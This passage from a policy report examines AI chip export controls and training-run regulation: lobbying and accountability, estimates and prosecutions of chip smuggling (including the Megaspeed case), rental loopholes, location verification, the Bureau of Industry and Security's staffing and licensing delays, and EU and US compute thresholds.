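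Officials would have to record their meetings with applicants, including those at the White House, to show how applicants had influenced decisions. Publishing the decisions alone would not show this. Later testimony is a poor substitute for such records. Cameron reports that Huang repeatedly told lawmakers he could not recall key details, and that all four lawmakers present were dissatisfied. White House lawyers had emailed Huang's team beforehand, urging them to think carefully about how disclosures could affect national security. Huang's lawyer said the White House lawyers had given no instruction to withhold anything.

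The 1997 supercomputer law was a fair test of a duty to give written reasons. It required the President to justify each increase in the threshold. In March 2001 GAO told Congress that the justification for the January 2001 increase did not cover all the significant military uses or assess their effect on national security. The justification for the 2002 increase had the same faults, and both increases went ahead.

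The requirement was still useful because it gave GAO a specific claim to check. Without the President's list of ten companies, the false forecast might never have been discovered. But the law did not block an increase when the reasons for it were bad. Lawmakers could have delayed each increase until GAO had reviewed the justification, though GAO's report on the 2002 change took about seven months.

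At present, a department reviewing an individual license has to give reasons only if it opposes the sale. Requiring reasons for approvals too would be a modest change. Reviewers would have to explain why they believed a customer's assurances, and a later investigator could see whether they had considered contrary evidence.

### Vetoes and bans on payments

Giving each department a veto, rather than just a right to appeal, would make lobbying harder because an applicant would have to persuade all of them. It would also block more harmless sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of four departments would wrongly approve 30% of dangerous sales and wrongly object to 10% of harmless ones. If all four have a veto and judge independently, they would approve only 0.8% of the dangerous sales but block 34% of the harmless ones.

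The supercomputer notification system of 1998 was close to this, since one agency's objection was usually enough to stop a sale. But the calculation assumes that the departments judge independently, and their heads all work for the President. If the President wants a sale, four vetoes may offer no more protection than one. Vetoes are more useful against pressure on a single bureau, such as Kessler reportedly put on BIS staff, because an official at the Defense or State Department could block the sale without having to win an appeal in a committee that Commerce chairs.

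A ban on payments would remove one reason for officials to approve a doubtful sale. The United States already has such a ban for license fees, and it did not prevent either deal. One weakness is enforcement, because the paying company agreed to the deal and may not want a court to undo it. Congress could give competitors or its own committees a clear right to sue, or it could make any license granted in return for payment invalid. Making the license invalid would give the applicant a strong reason to refuse the deal, because a later court ruling could turn its past shipments into violations.

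Even a well-enforced ban on fees would leave other ways for the government to profit. In December 2026 Trump said publicly that he had considered having the government take an equity stake in Nvidia. As a shareholder, the government would gain from the company's sales to China without charging for a license. To prevent this, lawmakers would also have to bar the government from owning shares in companies whose exports it licenses.

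## How computing power escapes each kind of control

Even a control that survives lobbying lets some computing power reach the people it is meant to exclude. This happens for four main reasons, not all of which affect fixed thresholds and case-by-case licensing equally.

| Cause | Example | More exposed instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Activity just outside the rule | Renting a chip that one may not buy | Fixed threshold |
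| Misuse by an approved user | A licensed buyer lets a military user onto its chips | Case-by-case licensing |
| Diversion through third parties | A company buys chips in one country and secretly sends them to another | Both |
| Supply from other countries | Buying from Huawei instead of Nvidia | Both |

Because the threshold was published, Nvidia could design chips to fit under it. Officials who judge each case can respond to an unusual plan, but only if someone is required to submit it to them. For years nobody needed a license to rent chips to a Chinese company, so Chinese companies could rent chips however strict officials were about sales.

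Licensing, unlike a flat ban, creates approved users who could misuse their chips. Officials lose most of their leverage once the chips arrive. They can revoke the license or refuse the next one, but the buyer still has the hardware.

Smugglers can evade both fixed thresholds and case-by-case licensing. A threshold based on a chip's speed doesn't account for who is buying it, and a licensing officer who checks the buyer may be looking at a front company. The effectiveness of licensing also depends heavily on which countries the requirement covers. Until November 2026, a company in Singapore or Malaysia normally needed no license unless its parent was in China or another restricted country, so officials could not examine most purchases there before the chips shipped.

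### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range is so wide because they had to rely on press investigations and other indirect evidence.

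The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade. That figure is a minimum and covers only those three months, so it can't be compared directly with the 2024 estimate.

If the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right, they make up only 0.7% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the biggest designers had shipped by late 2025. But that is a lot for Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, so 140,000 would be enough for 68 clusters of that size.

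### The main prosecutions

The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations.

| Case | Goods | Position of the defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | About 400 A100s exported, and attempts to export faster chips | Prosecutors charged four people |
| Texas, unsealed December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty, and prosecutors charged two others |
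| New York, March and December 2026 | More than $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea and two fugitives |

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted using false paperwork to export the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said more than $50 million of the funding came from China. They unsealed the case on December 8, 2025, the same day President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, so some of the chips in the case were of a type that sellers could soon apply to export lawfully. A government can reduce diversion by approving more sales, without reducing the computing power a rival gets.

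The New York case is much bigger. The defendants include a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and one of its former sales managers, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

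The alleged $2.5 billion also allows a rough check on the smuggling estimate. At about $245,000 per server, the price one buyer agreed to pay for H100 servers, it would buy some 10,000 servers with about 80,000 chips. The real number may be lower because newer chips cost more, and the scheme may have run for more than a year. Still, if the allegations are true, a single network moved tens of thousands of chips, which makes the bottom of the 2024 range look too low.

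Prosecutions are a poor measure of the total, because they depend on what investigators find and on how many cases they can pursue.

### Megaspeed

The New York case is connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

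The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

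Later that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to send these companies any item covered by US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. One of the seven, the Singapore company Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, for which BIS had approved 75,000 advanced chips earlier in the year.

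The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes internal records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but that includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The four largest orders for H100 and H200 servers cover 6,516 machines, or about 52,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. Apex appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. One of its agreements covers 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of servers in one of Megaspeed's H200 orders, so Megaspeed may have bought those servers to rent them to Alibaba.

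Another entry is an $804 million order for 249 modules with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The supplier was Aivres, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The order dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's refusal may therefore not have kept its chips from Megaspeed, since other firms build them into servers and sell those. But Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled, who used the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licenses.

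The most direct allegation of diversion came on December 8, 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, for conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. According to the indictment, Shao's electronics company has ties to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The week before, Jensen Huang had told Congress that he had seen no evidence of such diversion.

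Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which maintains that its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into the company and six other people continue. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to her. If that report is correct, somebody diverted the chips, but her link to the data center doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

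Officials took 17 months after inspecting Megaspeed to blacklist it. They could have acted sooner, because a listing requires only a risk of diversion, not proof of it.

### Renting chips abroad

A company in China that can't import a chip may still be able to use one in another country. It can send its data and software over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, for example, and run the software on the chips there. If it trains a model there, it can copy the finished weights back to China. Many of the smaller cloud companies in Southeast Asia serve Chinese customers this way, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

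Renting chips is less valuable to the customer than owning them, because the data center's owner can cut off access and the US government can put pressure on that owner. This is a reasonable argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips under supervision, particularly if they would otherwise buy smuggled ones. But cutting off a customer does not undo the training runs it has already finished.

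The rule of November 19, 2026 required a license to supply chips for large rentals. The threshold for Chinese and other restricted customers was 12,000,000 TPP in total, equal to about 758 H100s, which is small for the industry. A cluster of that size fits in about 95 servers and draws roughly one megawatt, while Megaspeed's Malaysian unit was renting 18 megawatts of capacity from a single landlord.

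An operator's linked data centers count together toward this total. If an operator has two linked sites, each providing 7,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, the total is 14,000,000 and the supplier needs a license. If the sites are not linked, neither reaches the threshold. This distinction makes sense for training, because chips at unconnected sites can't easily work on the same model, but it makes less sense for running finished models, since a company can divide its users among separate sites.

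The knowledge requirement is harder to apply. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. But they still have to show what the supplier knew or avoided learning. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement still applies when a manufacturer builds the chips into foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

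A data center's customers can change after its chips arrive. If it begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even one that played no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still applies to chips going to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia.

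The rule now requires a license for any quantity of advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and American-owned buyers are exempt only if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS cited the risk of diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence. Megaspeed had businesses in four of the five countries, which may help explain the choice. BIS also warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips. China's government called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

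The country requirement lets officials examine a buyer like Megaspeed before it gets any chips, which could reduce diversion. The rental threshold closes a lawful route to computing power but still allows smaller rentals just below it. It is too early to know how well either change works.

### Tracking, screening and small orders

If a chip could prove where it was, diversion would be much easier to detect. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

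Maximum distance = ½ × reply time × speed of light

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within eight milliseconds can be at most 1,200 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. That rules out mainland China, which is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A dishonest owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so faking the location would require a second machine near the server to answer in the chip's place. Chip designers try to prevent this by storing a secret key inside each chip.

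Burga, who works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that advanced chips can already report their locations, and that faking locations on a large scale would be very difficult. Burga concedes that an owner could take a chip offline. But a chip that stops reporting gives officials a reason to investigate. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could locate its chips in a similar way, but the software is optional, so smugglers can avoid tracking by not using it.

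Foreign buyers may also distrust any chip that sends data to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Location tracking also doesn't stop people from using chips remotely, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

Physical inspections can fail too. In the New York case, the defendants allegedly used fake servers to satisfy US inspectors after the real servers had gone to China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Automatic checks of the chips themselves would have been harder to satisfy with fake servers.

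Customer screening can help prevent both diversion and rental, but sellers lose revenue whenever it succeeds. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. But the indictment accuses people inside Super Micro of helping the scheme, and screening does little if a company's own staff evade it. DayOne, a large data center owner, decided to end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit only after the US blacklisted the unit, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported. Landlords and suppliers respond quickly to an official list, so adding suspicious companies sooner would probably help more than asking sellers to be more careful.

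The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made manufacturers do some of the checking. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made large numbers of processors that ended up in Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei was not the named customer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips. Factories must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest AI controls unless the designer is approved or other evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

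Limits on small orders are the simplest of these measures. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let many companies import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Burga expected this allowance to become the weakest part of the system, because shell companies are cheap to create, and proposed cutting it to 200. Moving 140,000 chips would then take 700 companies instead of 83, and each additional company would give investigators another chance to detect the evasion. The lower limit would burden universities and small firms that need somewhat more than 200 chips.

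Burga's proposal would have reduced that drawback by keeping the higher limit for chips with approved security features, such as location checks. Officials would judge each chip model once, then apply a fixed limit to every buyer. BIS has since rescinded this exception, but the rental threshold poses a similar problem. A limit per data center restrains a Chinese company only if someone also adds up what the company rents from different operators.

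### Chinese chips as a substitute

Tighter enforcement achieves less if Chinese companies can buy equivalent chips at home. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of an H100's. The bigger constraint has been how many chips Huawei can make, because China has no access to ASML's most advanced lithography machines and has a limited supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

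Huawei doesn't publish production figures, and outside estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026, around twice as many as in 2025. That many chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.2 billion. The nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would have a higher combined TPP, 9.2 billion, if Nvidia delivered them all.

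Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power was 5% of Nvidia's and would fall to 2% by 2027. Huawei's production would grow, but Nvidia's would grow faster. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei chips made up about 6% of the world total in 2025 is broadly consistent with this. Both estimates predate most of the 2026 production, and Huawei could do better if Chinese factories solve the memory problem.

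Jensen Huang has argued that controls speed up substitution by handing the Chinese market to Huawei. This is plausible, because Chinese buyers who can't rely on Nvidia have a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and their orders pay for Huawei's next designs. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapsed, but this is weak evidence that Chinese chips have caught up, since a company barred from selling its products will lose market share however good its rivals' chips are.

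Beijing's behavior suggests that China would keep replacing foreign chips even without the controls. In 2015, seven years before the US restricted AI chips, its "Made in China 2025" plan set out to reduce dependence on foreign chips. In 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and held back the H200 even when Washington allowed their sale. Looser controls might slow Huawei's growth a little, but they can't restore Nvidia's position if Beijing doesn't want that.

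Controls probably increase demand for Chinese chips while making them harder to produce, particularly when the US and its allies also restrict manufacturing equipment. For now, the shortage of chips seems to matter more than the added demand. In November 2026, a group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI was six to nine months behind America's, but that gap reflects smuggled and rented chips, better algorithms and distillation as well as domestic chip production.

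Foreign supply also affects where a threshold should be. If the only aim were to allow sales of chips no more powerful than those China can already make, a limit near 12,000 TPP would match Huawei's 910C. The ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 rule is 75% higher. Huawei can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, but it is short of chips.

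## The staff, skills and checks each instrument needs

Preventing leakage takes people who can write technical rules, judge foreign buyers and inspect data centers. Fixed thresholds and licensing create different work, but people can lie about numbers as easily as about customers, so both need investigators.

| Task | Fixed threshold | Case-by-case licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Engineers define the measure, choose a number and revise both | Officials write a review policy, which can stay vague |
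| Deciding | Staff answer questions about whether the rule applies | Staff study each buyer and use, and consult other departments |
| Checking afterwards | Auditors verify reported numbers and look for people who never reported | Inspectors check each buyer against its own license conditions |

Exporters still ask many questions about fixed rules. According to GAO, in 2023 BIS handled 3,700 requests to classify products and determined 3,411 times whether a particular transaction needed a license. These figures cover all the goods BIS controls, and AI chips are a small part of those.

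Writing a good threshold also takes outside expertise. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026), a US-China Business Council survey of 31 companies, found that half the respondents cited a lack of meetings of BIS's technical advisory committees. BIS has reportedly cut back most of these meetings since 2025.

### The bureau's resources

The budget figures below come from two trade law firms, in Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The enforcement figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* by Kessler (2026), the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the other staffing figures come from GAO. The figures for 2024 and 2025 applications come from the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*.

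| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $235 million for fiscal 2026 | $450 million requested for 2027 |
| Funded positions | 585 in fiscal 2024, with 52 vacant | 1,077 requested for 2027 |
| Licensing unit | 218 positions in fiscal 2024 | 217 in 2013 |
| Enforcement unit | 299 positions in fiscal 2026 | 669 requested for 2027 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 requested for 2027 |
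| Applications processed | About 30,500 in 2025 | 37,943 in fiscal 2023 |
| Average processing time | 62 days in 2025 | 60 in 2024, 38 in fiscal 2023 |

The annual report for 2025 doesn't give a denial rate. BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, but the other 15% includes both returned and denied applications. According to *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, counting returned applications lowers the acceptance rate for China by 20 percentage points.

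BIS's licensing unit was almost the same size in 2024 as in 2013, although applications had risen by 53% by 2023. The yearly number of applications per position rose from 114 to about 174, and the unit also writes regulations. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016. BIS officials said unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning beyond the annual budget.

BIS's headcount fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from spring 2026. If the 533 filled positions in GAO's count are the right starting point, about 430 people remained. At least 15 licensing officers had left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July, but most of its new money was for enforcement. The 2027 request would add only 38 positions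 to the licensing unit, for engineers and technical experts who would mainly support enforcement.

Reviewers also need information about buyers. The other departments have trouble getting it, and more licensing officers would not solve that problem. BIS writes reports on how risky foreign companies are, but GAO found that it stored them on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff could open. Energy officials didn't always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denial just to start the formal dispute process, in which BIS had to share more information.

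### Why applications waited in 2025 and 2026

The average licensing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, but BIS's figure of 60 days for 2024 suggests that most of the slowdown came before the Trump administration. Critics usually compare 2025 with 2023 and blame that administration. Outsiders could not easily check the 2024 figure because BIS had not published its annual report for that year by July 2026, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for it in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

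The average processing time for completed applications also leaves out those still waiting. If officials finish the easy cases and set the hard ones aside, the average can look short while some applicants wait for a year. Two surveys suggest this happened. In Zheng's July 2026 survey, 66% of companies had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from early 2026, 56% reported that reviews averaged more than 180 days.

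Both surveys had only 31 respondents, and CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Two-thirds of the CSIS respondents were in the semiconductor industry. The surveys therefore give a poor estimate of the average wait for all exporters, but they are fairly good evidence that many technology companies waited far longer than 62 days.

A government shutdown delayed licensing by closing much of the system for 43 days in late 2025. Soon after the administration took office, officials had also told licensing staff to suspend all processing, and that pause was in effect in March 2025. The loss of experienced staff probably slowed reviews too, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier suggests in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

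The role of senior officials is more disputed. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and said tighter control had not caused a backlog. But routine sign-off at the top would be a problem, because BIS processes about 122 applications per working day, and spending five minutes on each would take one official about ten hours.

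Some delays may have been deliberate. Several respondents told CSIS that officials seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage until the bureau's leaders settled on a policy. Companies that mainly exported to China reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other companies, of which there were only seven. Holding an application can block a sale as effectively as denying it, and officials don't have to give reasons for a hold.

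Slow reviews also favor well-connected applicants. CSIS found companies hiring law firms with personal ties to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that when semiconductor companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him to get a license approved.

### What happens near full load

A simple queue shows why delays can grow suddenly. Suppose applications arrive at random, and one team handles them in turn, taking longer over some than others. In the standard version of this model,

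Average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both in cases per month, and the result, in months, includes both waiting and review. For an office that can handle 100 cases a month:

| Arrivals per month | Spare capacity | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 5 | 6 days |
| 99 | 1 | 30 days |

At 100 arrivals, the backlog grows without limit because reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. An office with plenty of spare capacity clears a busy week's backlog quickly, but one near full load is still clearing it when the next busy week comes.

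If this office starts with 80 arrivals and its capacity falls by 19%, from 100 to 81, the average time rises from 1.5 days to a month. But Bloomberg's source inside the process said applications to BIS fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025. If arrivals also fall by 15%, to 68, the average time is only 2.3 days. Staff losses alone therefore don't explain the long waits well, unless BIS was already close to full load or lost its most productive people.

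The model leaves out a lot. BIS has many licensing officers working in parallel, and some cases need much more work than others. Other departments have up to 30 days to respond, however short the queue is. The formula gives a long-run average, which an office at 99% of capacity would take years to reach. In practice, applicants give up or officials review cases less carefully before then. If leaders are holding applications back until they settle a policy, hiring more reviewers won't release them.

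Still, a fixed threshold can help a licensing office by keeping some cases out of the queue. Reducing arrivals from 99 to 95 cuts the average time by 80%, so a slightly looser threshold can speed up every remaining case. The November 2026 rule instead added cases by requiring licenses for five more countries and for large rentals. These cases may also take longer than ordinary exports because, as Bureaucracy Times notes, officials may have to consider who a data center's customers and owners are.

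### Inspecting computers in the 1990s

The 1997 supercomputer law required Commerce to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that companies exported to tier 3 countries. Companies exported 390 of these machines in the first year, and Commerce completed inspections of 104, or 27%, according to GAO.

| Destination | Computers exported | Inspected |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
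| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |

China caused most of the shortfall. It allowed no inspections until it reached an agreement with the Commerce Department in June 1998, and it still refused them for the 105 computers shipped before then. Another 82 computers arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that the agreement required for inspections, but US rules didn't require exporters to get one until early 1999.

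Inspectors recorded a machine's serial number and location, looked for upgrades and asked who could use it remotely. They could check where a computer was much more easily than what people ran on it. The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed inspections were favorable. That count made the results look better than they were, because it left out an unfinished inspection that had found a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

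Commerce complained that the inspections took enforcement staff away from investigations, although it could not name a case that had suffered. The duty was also badly designed, because the law still required inspections of machines above 2,000 MTOPS after the government raised the licensing thresholds in 1999. Commerce therefore had to keep inspecting machines it no longer thought worth licensing. By 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue.

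### Inspecting AI chips now

BIS now chooses which exports to check. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from 1,509 in 2023. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them, or about 65 each if there were 25 officers.

Only 54 of the checks took place before BIS decided on a license, or about one for every 565 applications it processed in 2025. The other 1,786 came after shipment. This balance looks wrong for AI chips, because a visit before approval can reveal an empty office while officials can still refuse the sale, but a visit after shipment may reveal only that the chips are gone.

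Inspectors still need cooperation from the buyer's government. In October 2022 BIS adopted a fixed timetable for responding when a government prevents a check. After 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the buyer to a warning list, the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List. This is a sensible use of a fixed rule, because a foreign government can no longer delay checks indefinitely without consequences for its own companies.

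The 21 license applications approved in 2026 covered an average of about 42,000 chips each, enough to fill more than 5,200 eight-chip servers. With so few approvals, inspectors could visit every buyer, but they could not examine every chip in a short visit.

Random sampling would make the visits manageable. Suppose a buyer has secretly moved 1% of its 5,200 servers, or 52 machines. If inspectors choose 300 servers at random from the delivery records and ask to see each one, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If 5% were missing, checking about 60 would give them the same chance. This works only if inspectors can confirm each server's identity, since smugglers can substitute fakes. It also doesn't show who uses the chips remotely.

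Careful checks would also cost little compared with the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts the licensing unit's defense-related funding at $35.1 million for fiscal 2024, or roughly $1,000 per application. At H200 prices, 42,000 chips are worth more than $1 billion. A $500,000 review and inspection would cost less than 0.05% of that.

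Inspectors can enforce only the conditions that remain in the license. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the departments had agreed on those conditions. BIS said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant to the export, but it had not consulted the department that wanted them. Someone also has to act on what inspectors find. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials allege that the Commerce Department failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

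### Who would police training runs

A regulator of training runs would handle far fewer cases than BIS does, since only about 20 models appeared to be over the EU threshold at the end of 2024. But its staff would need to understand how developers build and test the most advanced models, and AI companies pay people with that knowledge much more than governments do.

The EU AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but not all of them worked on supervision. The office also promotes AI research and industry, and only one of its five original units was for AI safety. To add expertise, the Commission sought outside contractors in 2025 for about €9 million of work on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to risky models.

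The office has strong legal powers but may not have enough engineers to use them against several large companies at once. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models directly or through experts, and restrict models on the European market or withdraw them from it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

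The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the opposite problem, because it has technical expertise but few legal powers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research agency within the Commerce Department that mostly develops measurements and technical standards. The center took over from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Its staff test models for abilities such as hacking, and in 2025 they published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The center was set up to work with companies through voluntary agreements, and it had no power of its own to demand a developer's training records, stop a run or impose a fine.

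Funding has also been limited. Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, while Britain's equivalent began with £100 million. If the United States adopted a training-run gate, it could give CAISI legal powers or have CAISI's engineers advise an agency that already has them, such as BIS. The second arrangement would be quicker but would add work to a bureau already struggling with its caseload.

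### Whether a fixed number is cheap to enforce

The argument that fixed rules are cheap holds best for chip speed. Chipmakers publish it, thousands of customers can measure it, and a laboratory can test a small sample. Other numbers in the chip rules are harder to check. The H200's 50% limit depends on American shipments, which the exporter itself reports in its certification. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of these certifications, which means auditing sales records as well as testing chips.

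Training compute is even harder to check, because the developer produces the number and usually keeps the evidence secret. An auditor could compare an estimate based on the model's size and data with one based on the hardware. A large difference would suggest that something was missing from the count.

An auditor could use this comparison to catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true compute, but not to settle a close case. For example, 31,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% of their peak speed and about 1.07 × 10^26 at 45%. The auditor would need detailed logs to know which side of a 10^26 threshold the run was on. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow developers to report an estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a run reported as 9 × 10^24 could be as large as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

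Even so, auditing declared runs need not take many people. If each audit occupied three specialists for a month, ten full-time specialists could handle 40 runs a year. Judging whether each model is safe would take much more work, so a fixed threshold saves effort at this stage.

Finding undeclared runs is the expensive part. A developer that never reports leaves no file to audit, so officials need information from cloud companies, chip sellers and employees, and they need investigators to follow it up. As a rough guide to the cost, BIS's enforcement unit received $122 million in fiscal 2026, just over half of the bureau's total budget, and Kessler told Congress that its staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle.

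## Laws and proposals that gate large training runs

Rules that gate training runs may require a developer to report a run, get permission for it or cancel it. The laws in the European Union, California and New York mainly require reporting and safety work. Permission schemes and caps are still proposals, although several bills before Congress in 2026 would let officials block or suspend a model.

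Most of the American laws and proposals use the same threshold, 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced it, and later bills copied it. Companies and legislators have argued much more about which developers above the threshold should have duties, what those duties should be and what officials may do about a dangerous model than about the threshold itself.

### Reporting and safety duties

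Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered both planned and ongoing training runs. According to Heim and Koessler, developers had to report the run and how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before any finished model was known to have passed 10^26, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

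The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a planned run will pass it, so the Commission should hear about most large runs before they start. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

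A developer above the threshold can rebut the presumption by persuading the Commission that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its benchmark results, its training data and how many businesses use it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the developer has to argue for an exemption or the Commission has to find the model and justify designating it.

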